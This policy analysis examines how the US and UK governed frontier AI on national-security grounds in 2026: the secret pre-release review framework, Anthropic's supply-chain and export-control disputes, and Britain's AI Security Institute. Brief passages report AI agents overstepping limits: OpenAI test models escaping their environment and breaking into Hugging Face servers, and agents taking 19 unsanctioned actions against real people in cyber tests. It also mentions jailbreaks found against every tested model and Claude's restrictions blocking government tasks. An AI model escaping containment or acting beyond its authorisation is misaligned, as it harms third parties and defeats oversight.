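A week after the signing, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Hickok, the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its model assessments. Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about this on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He did not object to the NSA, whose cybersecurity expertise he called "world-class", but he wanted it to work alongside CAISI, and he wanted CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on published tests and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

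CAISI still published some findings. In July, it and Britain's institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna cited this assessment in August, when he complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish its findings "as appropriate". Khanna also asked Lutnick to explain reports that CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies.

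The Associated Press's report in November that the unit "has stopped publishing its research" is slightly too broad. The unit still publishes some of its methods, such as a draft guide to measuring "uplift" (how much an AI system helps someone do a task they could not otherwise do), on which NIST is taking public comments until February 2027. It has also published at least one finding about a Chinese model, but no assessment of an American model seems to have appeared since June.

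The unit has also been renamed again. According to NIST, it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes Trump's preferred term for AI. In October, according to Reuters, the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Some people think this could bring more influence and money to the unit, which has only $10 million a year. Others fear that political staff will soften its findings. An informal arrangement also leaves legislators without a document that shows who is in charge.

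### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official confirmed that the document was complete but refused to describe it, saying that some things might not be classified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

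On August 4, White House staff walked a group of companies through the final version of the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them, and Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds Microsoft. The companies could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, so they had to work from memory. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that uninvited firms might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

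Axios and Fortune pieced together some of the contents from people who had attended or heard about the meeting. The fullest account is in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks.
- Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials might add them later.
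- During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. The developer's own employees have limited access.
- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to release as possible.

Nobody at the meeting seems to have learned what "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" means. One person told Axios that the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean". The classified benchmark was supposed to settle this. It may do so with a threshold the companies were not allowed to see, or officials may not yet have agreed on one, and outsiders cannot tell which.

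The instruction to submit nearly finished models also leaves earlier internal testing outside the review. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A review that starts shortly before release would probably have come too late to prevent this. According to Axios, the framework also has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that models cause before release. OpenAI published a 37-page account in August anyway, and two independent research groups it had invited to investigate published their own. The public learned a good deal about the accident within about six weeks, but could not find out whether the government tests for the same behaviour.

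Allies of both parties pressed the government to publish the framework. Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 in a letter led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, signed it with Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more regulation. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies keep smaller rivals down. They also pointed out that Congress was writing AI legislation without seeing how the existing system worked.

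### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under FOIA. It also requested the names of the participating companies, the legal authority for the scheme and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the June order had created for software vulnerabilities. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". On September 1 the group sued that office, the science adviser's office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It did not sue the NSA, which can withhold records under its own statute.

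In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy said it did not want classified information. It left the benchmark and the threshold out of its request and asked for the "procedural and contractual architecture". It argued that speed mattered because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so each delay means more decisions are made under rules that outsiders cannot read. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30.

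The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, refused to release anything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The office had found 30 records with 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the list that came with the refusal:

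- **The framework** is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government withheld it on grounds of national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect internal advice.
- **A draft of an executive order on AI security**, also seven pages, dates from May 24. The government withheld it as privileged advice.
- **Twenty-eight messages to AI developers**, almost all of them emails, date from June 25 to September 17. In them, officials identified the trusted partners that could use a covered model before release. The government withheld these for national security, under the 2015 law, and as confidential business information.

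This list shows that officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the process. The government said it withheld the partners' names because it had derived them from confidential customer lists. If so, partners may usually get early access by already being customers of a large developer. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the scheme, the only record the government could identify was a draft written nine days before Trump signed the order.

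The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material. In August a White House official implied that the framework was not classified. Perhaps the official was wrong, or somebody classified the document afterwards. A judge could settle the matter by reading the seven pages, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling as of early November.

### Which reasons for secrecy hold up?

According to Mitchell, when the framework was new, officials defended its secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still changing. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked for its reasons. The October letter added the privileges and the protection of business information as reasons. These reasons vary considerably in strength, and each fits some of the withheld material much better than the rest.

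The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong. Hickok, one of the order's harsher critics, accepts that classifying it keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Chilson's distinction is hard to dispute. A developer needs to know which office to contact, what the government may do with the model, who else will see it and how to object to a decision. None of that information would help an adversary defeat the test. Some details of how companies must store their models could help a thief, but officials could redact those. The government says it cannot release any meaningful passage from the seven pages, even though the executive order already describes the outline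 and reporters have published several of the details.

Frequent changes to the document are a weak reason not to publish it. Agencies regularly publish drafts to find out what is wrong with them, as NIST is doing with its guide to uplift. If a rule changes often, the people who have to follow it need the current version even more.

Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is a harder question. A spy who knew which utility had an unreleased model would know where to try to steal it, and companies have ordinary reasons to keep their customer lists private. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners, and perhaps the number in each industry, without naming any. Protect Democracy worries that companies or countries might get access through favouritism or undue influence. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but there is also no public information that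 would reveal it, so somebody outside the executive branch should at least be able to check the names in private.

It is reasonable for legal privilege to protect lawyers' drafts so that they can give frank advice, but the government can still write a paragraph explaining which statute allows it to run the scheme.

The Kimi K3 assessment further weakens the government's case. Less than two months after the order, American officials helped publish a finding about a powerful model's cyber abilities, so they evidently did not think every result was too dangerous to release.

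### Is the review a licence?

Supporters of the order describe it in modest terms. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) called it an "early look" at powerful models. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The Congressional Research Service worried instead that developers might decline to take part, leaving gaps in what the government could see.

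Critics think events in June have already shown that the review is not voluntary in practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26, the writer says he had predicted that the order would work as an involuntary preapproval system. Since then, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, and OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

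The critics argue that a developer that has watched the government take a rival's best model offline will find it hard to refuse a polite request. Companies may also want the review, since Nolan reports a fear among smaller developers that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models. The messages to developers about trusted partners also support the critics, since they show officials clearing particular customers over almost three months.

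Still, "licence" overstates what anyone can prove. The evidence fits the narrower claim that the government now influences when the most capable closed models come out and who gets them first. Open models are exempt, and many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside the framework. OpenAI had released Astra by early September, even though it was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Nobody has reported officials using the framework to block a release permanently.

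This informal influence is in some ways worse for accountability than a licensing requirement. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to issue a decision that the applicant can read and appeal. OpenAI received a request with no public order. A business that lost access to GPT-5.6 as a result had no government decision to challenge, and officials could say, accurately, that OpenAI had made the choice. The executive order also creates no right enforceable against the government in court. Such clauses are routine, but this one means that a company cannot sue solely because officials failed to follow the order's procedure.

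### Before and after June

Bovens's three steps, informing a forum, answering its questions and facing consequences, make it possible to compare the two arrangements.

| | CAISI before June | The system since June |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Published some evaluations, but kept most results private | Benchmark, framework and partner names withheld; a few publications from CAISI |
| Questioning | Legislators could question the Commerce Department; researchers could dispute published tests | Legislators write letters; invited companies comment; a judge may read the framework |
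| Consequences | Congress could cut its budget; the White House could dismiss its head | Congress could change the law; a court could order disclosure; developers have no formal decision to appeal |

The public lost some information, though less than the strongest criticism implies, because CAISI had never published most of its work. The larger change is in how officials use test results. They have more influence over the market than before, and outsiders know less about how they use it. Before June, a mistake in a CAISI test led to a misleading report, but a mistake by the NSA now may cause a developer to delay a product for weeks, or a hospital to wait while a trusted partner gets to use a better defensive tool.

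The harm to questioning is less obvious. Budd, Khanna and 28 organisations all asked pointed questions, but they had to base them on press reports. When the companies told officials that parts of the framework were unclear, they could refer to the text, but Khanna, the coalition and an academic who wanted to suggest a better definition could not. Conner lists other basic matters that were still open in October, such as whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

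The security label is only partly to blame for this. The White House had removed Burns and moved closer to CAISI's management before Trump signed the order, and no classification rule required it to withhold a document that one of its own officials treated as unclassified. An administration that liked to work privately could also have hidden a framework for reviewing medicines, but it would have found that harder to defend. When Protect Democracy sued, national security gave the government an exemption that judges rarely overrule, and the June order had already excluded the test itself from public view.

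Some accountability may exist out of public view. Members of the congressional intelligence committees may already have asked the director in a closed session how the threshold works, which models have passed it and who the trusted partners are, and neither committee has to announce that it asked.

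## What recourse is there when a security order names one AI company?

In 2026 the US government twice took formal action against the AI developer Anthropic on security grounds. In March the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded the company's models from its supply chain. In June the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic challenged the first action in court and negotiated over the second, so the two cases together test most of the remedies open to a company.

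### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use the models for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to replace these terms with a clause allowing all lawful uses. Judge Rita Lin recounts the negotiations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not drop the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI.

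On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, the department would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The department was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly two days later. In a social media post on February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received a formal letter on March 4.

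The department relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces, which dates from 2011, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems when "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one there and one in San Francisco.

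### Who should set limits on military use?

Hegseth argued that the future of the armed forces was a matter for the president and the American people, not for "unelected tech executives". He also worried that officers planning an operation could not be sure their software would work. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who ran the negotiations, thought Anthropic might make it stop working. Michael said the company had told him in December that the department would have to call for permission in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions.

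An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he did not object to that use.

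Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes the most reasonable version of the government's case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it. The Pentagon's spokesman also said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or autonomous weapons that work without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If so, the dispute was mainly about who decides which uses are allowed.

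Amodei accepted that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not reliable enough for them, and Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that the company has never tested it for that purpose. On surveillance, he argued that existing law does not address what AI makes possible. For example, if an agency lawfully bought location records for a whole city, a few analysts could investigate a handful of people, but a model could profile every resident. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

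The government has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is unelected, and the company can change the terms it offers at any time. The company had already given up most of its restrictions in private.

But a clause allowing "any lawful use" leaves open who decides what is lawful. The officials who collected Americans' telephone records thought they were following the law, under an interpretation they kept secret for years. A supplier's refusal to take part could make such a programme harder to start. Anthropic's restrictions would still have been a weak safeguard, because the company cannot see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. This weakens both sides' arguments, because a company in that position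 has little of the "veto power" that Hegseth complained about and cannot protect the public very well.

Neither Hegseth's clause nor Anthropic's terms were put to a vote. Congress could settle the matter with a law, such as one requiring a warrant before an agency uses AI to profile Americans.

### Two courts, two answers

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason to distrust the company.

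The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The company provided evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the government stopped relying on the memo's claim. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide faults in a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to install it. She also pointed to an email about a new contract that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote, "we are very close here".

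According to Lin's order, section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. But she accepted that the department could stop buying from Anthropic for ordinary reasons.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, three judges refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the same judges voted two to one to uphold the exclusion.

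Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Its definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department will eventually need new versions. The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

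On free speech, the majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. On notice, it found that any mistake was harmless. It reasoned that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, since the department sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth still refused on June 3 to reconsider. The finding on notice is the least convincing part of the ruling. Hegseth had publicly announced on February 27 that his decision was "final", so Anthropic's later chance to respond was not much of a hearing.

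Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" in the 2018 act refers to deceptive and subversive acts because it appears in a list with "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, similarly argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers.

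The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Lin was also judging more measures, including Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which the government's lawyers admitted had no basis in statute. A ban that extends to the housing finance agency looks more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own systems does. The courts do disagree about why Hegseth acted, which matters most for the next company that considers criticising the department.

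Lin's ruling removed the narrower designation, the boycott and the orders from other agencies. The exclusion under the 2018 act remains, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use for defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

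The government gained little from secrecy in this dispute. Its lawyers filed the whole administrative record on the San Francisco court's public docket, where anyone could read Michael's memo. The government won in Washington because Congress had written a broad law and two judges thought they owed the department more deference on national security.

Congress was supposed to provide another check. Contractors normally get notice before the government bars them, but section 3252 lets the secretary skip that notice. In return, the secretary must explain to congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without that explanation, and the committees did not ask for it.

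### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On June 12 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS NewsHour. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and also builds its own. The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export-licence requirement on a named company without a published rule.

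Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when that person is in the United States. The letter therefore covered foreign users everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept older models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials cited the department's export-control authority and national security, but Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for their position.

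Officials blamed the company's conduct. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had been unwilling to deal with the weakness and that its staff claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. Several sources said the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of Trump's executive order on frontier models. Officials in several departments felt Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more seriously.

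A source close to the company denied nearly all of this. The source said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Nearly everyone in the article is anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If the release was a test of the executive order, the timing was odd, because Trump had signed the order only a week earlier and the agencies had not yet written the procedure that companies were supposed to follow.

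In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, testified before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need that review and that this one did not get it. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he referred them to CAISI.

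Members of both parties were unhappy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Congress had some leverage because the bureau wanted $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. But the department had already withdrawn the restriction on June 30, after about two and a half weeks of talks. S&P Global calls the withdrawal a partial reversal.

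### How the two actions compare

| | Supply-chain exclusion | June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A three-day ultimatum about the contract, but no advance notice of the security findings | Calls on the day of the letter |
| Reasons | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw after suing | National security, with few details in writing |
| Hearing | A written appeal to Hegseth after the decision | Private talks with officials |
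| Outside review | Two federal courts, with opposite results | A House hearing after the restriction ended |
| Speed | First injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued; appeal unresolved after almost nine months | Over in 18 days |

Anthropic got much better answers from its lawsuits than from the talks in June. The lawsuits forced the government to produce its memo and abandon a false claim about how Claude works, and two courts then explained their conclusions in public. The talks left the public with only anonymous stories about a wellness retreat, though they restored customers' access to the models sooner.

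A lawsuit over the letter would probably have been much harder to win, because most export-control decisions are exempt from ordinary court review. Anthropic would also have been suing the officials it was negotiating with. Even if a judge had moved as fast as Lin did in March, the injunction would have come on June 29, a day before the restriction ended.

Both cases also involve an unusually strong company. Anthropic could hire a large legal team, and over a hundred business customers contacted it about the March measures, so it had plenty of evidence of the damage to show a court. A start-up might not have survived 18 days without its only product.

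### What private bargaining means for the public

The public was not a party to either dispute, but both affected it. Citizens have an interest in whether the armed forces use AI to watch them. A hospital that relied on Fable lost it overnight, but it would also have been in danger if criminals had used the model to attack its network.

Outsiders could at least present their views in court. The D.C. Circuit accepted briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. Most of the briefs supported Anthropic, and the docket lists one supporting the government, from Thayer. The government still won, but anyone can read the arguments and ask a candidate for Congress to change the 2018 act.

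The June talks had no equivalent. Anthropic wanted its models back on sale, and officials wanted a fix and perhaps some deference. The two sides could have agreed on a sensible repair, but they could also have left a real weakness in place because the shutdown was becoming embarrassing, or agreed that the company would show officials its next model first. A company's interests may overlap with those of its users, but it has no duty to negotiate on their behalf.

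A company's most obvious recourse is to go public, but the March dispute shows why it might hesitate. In his memo, Michael counted Anthropic's statements to the press as evidence that the company was dangerous. Officials can reasonably dislike negotiating through newspapers, but if they treat a supplier as a security risk for speaking publicly, the public will usually learn about such disputes only after the two sides have settled them. Thirty-eight people working in AI told Lin that the government's actions were already discouraging open debate in their field.

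### When is a swift order justified?

Some dangers would justify an order within hours. If a public model let anyone break into hospital networks, officials could not reasonably wait sixty days for comments. Lin accepted this principle. Courts let the government act first and hear objections later when delay would defeat the purpose of acting, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it.

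Urgency was easier to justify for the June letter than for the March exclusion. Fable was already public, so each day gave attackers more time to exploit the weakness. In March, the department gave itself about six months to remove Claude and kept negotiating for a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The D.C. Circuit nonetheless accepted that the department had to move quickly.

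It is still unclear how dangerous Fable was. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, told Sy and Hudgins that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report considered the shutdown an overreaction. But Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. If that is right, the government had good reason to worry, even if the first few examples seemed minor.

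The letter was also poorly suited to this danger, because a licence requirement for foreigners would leave an American criminal free to use the same trick. It blocked all users only because Anthropic could not sort them by nationality. Officials seem to have used export controls because they were the fastest power available.

A short emergency can justify acting without a hearing on the first day, but not going 18 days without a written explanation. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order after two crashes. It published the order the same day, with a short account of the evidence from the wreckage and satellite data. The Commerce Department could have given a similar account without describing the technique, for example by saying what kind of attack it feared, who had confirmed the weakness and what would end the restriction.

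Anthropic said on June 12 that officials should be able to "block unsafe deployments" under a fair and transparent process set by statute. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. His remark supports critics who doubt that the order's review is voluntary.

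## How do Britain and the European Union handle AI and national security?

In the United States, it is hard to tell how much scrutiny disappeared because AI became a security matter and how much because of the people in charge. In 2026 the same administration gave the NSA a lead role, fought with one large developer and took closer control of its civilian testers. Britain and the European Union (EU) help to separate the two causes. Britain put "security" in the name of its AI testing body more than a year before Trump's order but kept the body in a civilian ministry. The EU left national security out of its main AI law.

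### A new name for Britain's testers

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study all the risks of AI, including social harms, according to eWeek. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said AISI would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse of AI.

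In the same press release, Kyle promised the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the new name mostly ruled out work the institute had seldom done.

Ten days later, Kyle explained the decision to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that AI's abilities "most relevant to national security" had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. The committee received these reasons only after he had announced the change.

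The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the industry, saw a turn towards military use. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cites the partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle described that partnership as assessing what AI models can do, which is quite different from putting them into weapons. In a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Lilly Pijnenburg Muller of King's College London argues that as British policy merges AI with cybersecurity, it relies on technical experts and on companies' visions of the future, which leaves less room for democratic debate.

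The AI Security Institute's renaming hardly counts as a successful securitising move. It gave nobody new power over AI companies, and the Home Office gained only a share in one team. The institute also kept publishing, sometimes on subjects only loosely connected to security. In June 2026, for example, it released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

The institute does have ties to the intelligence world. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two other directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

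### What the institute publishes

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI, based on two years of testing more than 30 models. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

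The AI Security Institute later measured how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. It put the gap at four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter gap is a problem for developers that rely on keeping their best models closed and for governments that rely on export controls.

The institute's most awkward publication was about its own mistake. In August 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, but a few went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. The institute named both companies, although it had set up the test itself.

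The AI Security Institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of them in late September: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. The National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, and the institute still published an account of it.

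In November the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham discussed the warning publicly with the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, and had the institute publish the letter that afternoon. This is a good example of a government explaining a security concern to a forum that can question it, but publication depended on the prime minister, who could have kept the letter private.

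Much of the institute's work is not public. The trends report gives aggregated results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes, so it would be little help to a hospital choosing between two companies' models. Some individual findings appear in the documents that developers publish with new models. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by CAISI. But the companies write these documents and decide how to describe the findings.

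Anyone can request records from Britain's AI Security Institute because it belongs to an ordinary ministry. However, British freedom-of-information law has an absolute exemption for anything that GCHQ supplied or that relates to it. This covers whatever the institute received from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. There are good reasons to withhold a working jailbreak, but the exemption also applies to harmless information.

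### Seventeen days without early access

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that all of this work depends on developers' goodwill.

That goodwill proved fragile in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that early in the month Anthropic left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so before releasing a model. On September 22 Anthropic and OpenAI released several more models. The White House's cyber office had asked both companies to keep them from the British until American agencies finished their own review, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic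 could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners.

The US government dropped the request after 17 days. On October 12 the British government said the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

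The American reason is defensible, since a country may want to repair its own networks before more people learn what a new model can break into. But officials whom British voters cannot elect or question had suspended part of Britain's AI testing by asking two private companies for a favour. Onwurah's committee could summon a British minister, but the minister could not reverse the decision. A British law requiring access would have put the companies in a difficult position, but it would at least have given Parliament a rule to enforce.

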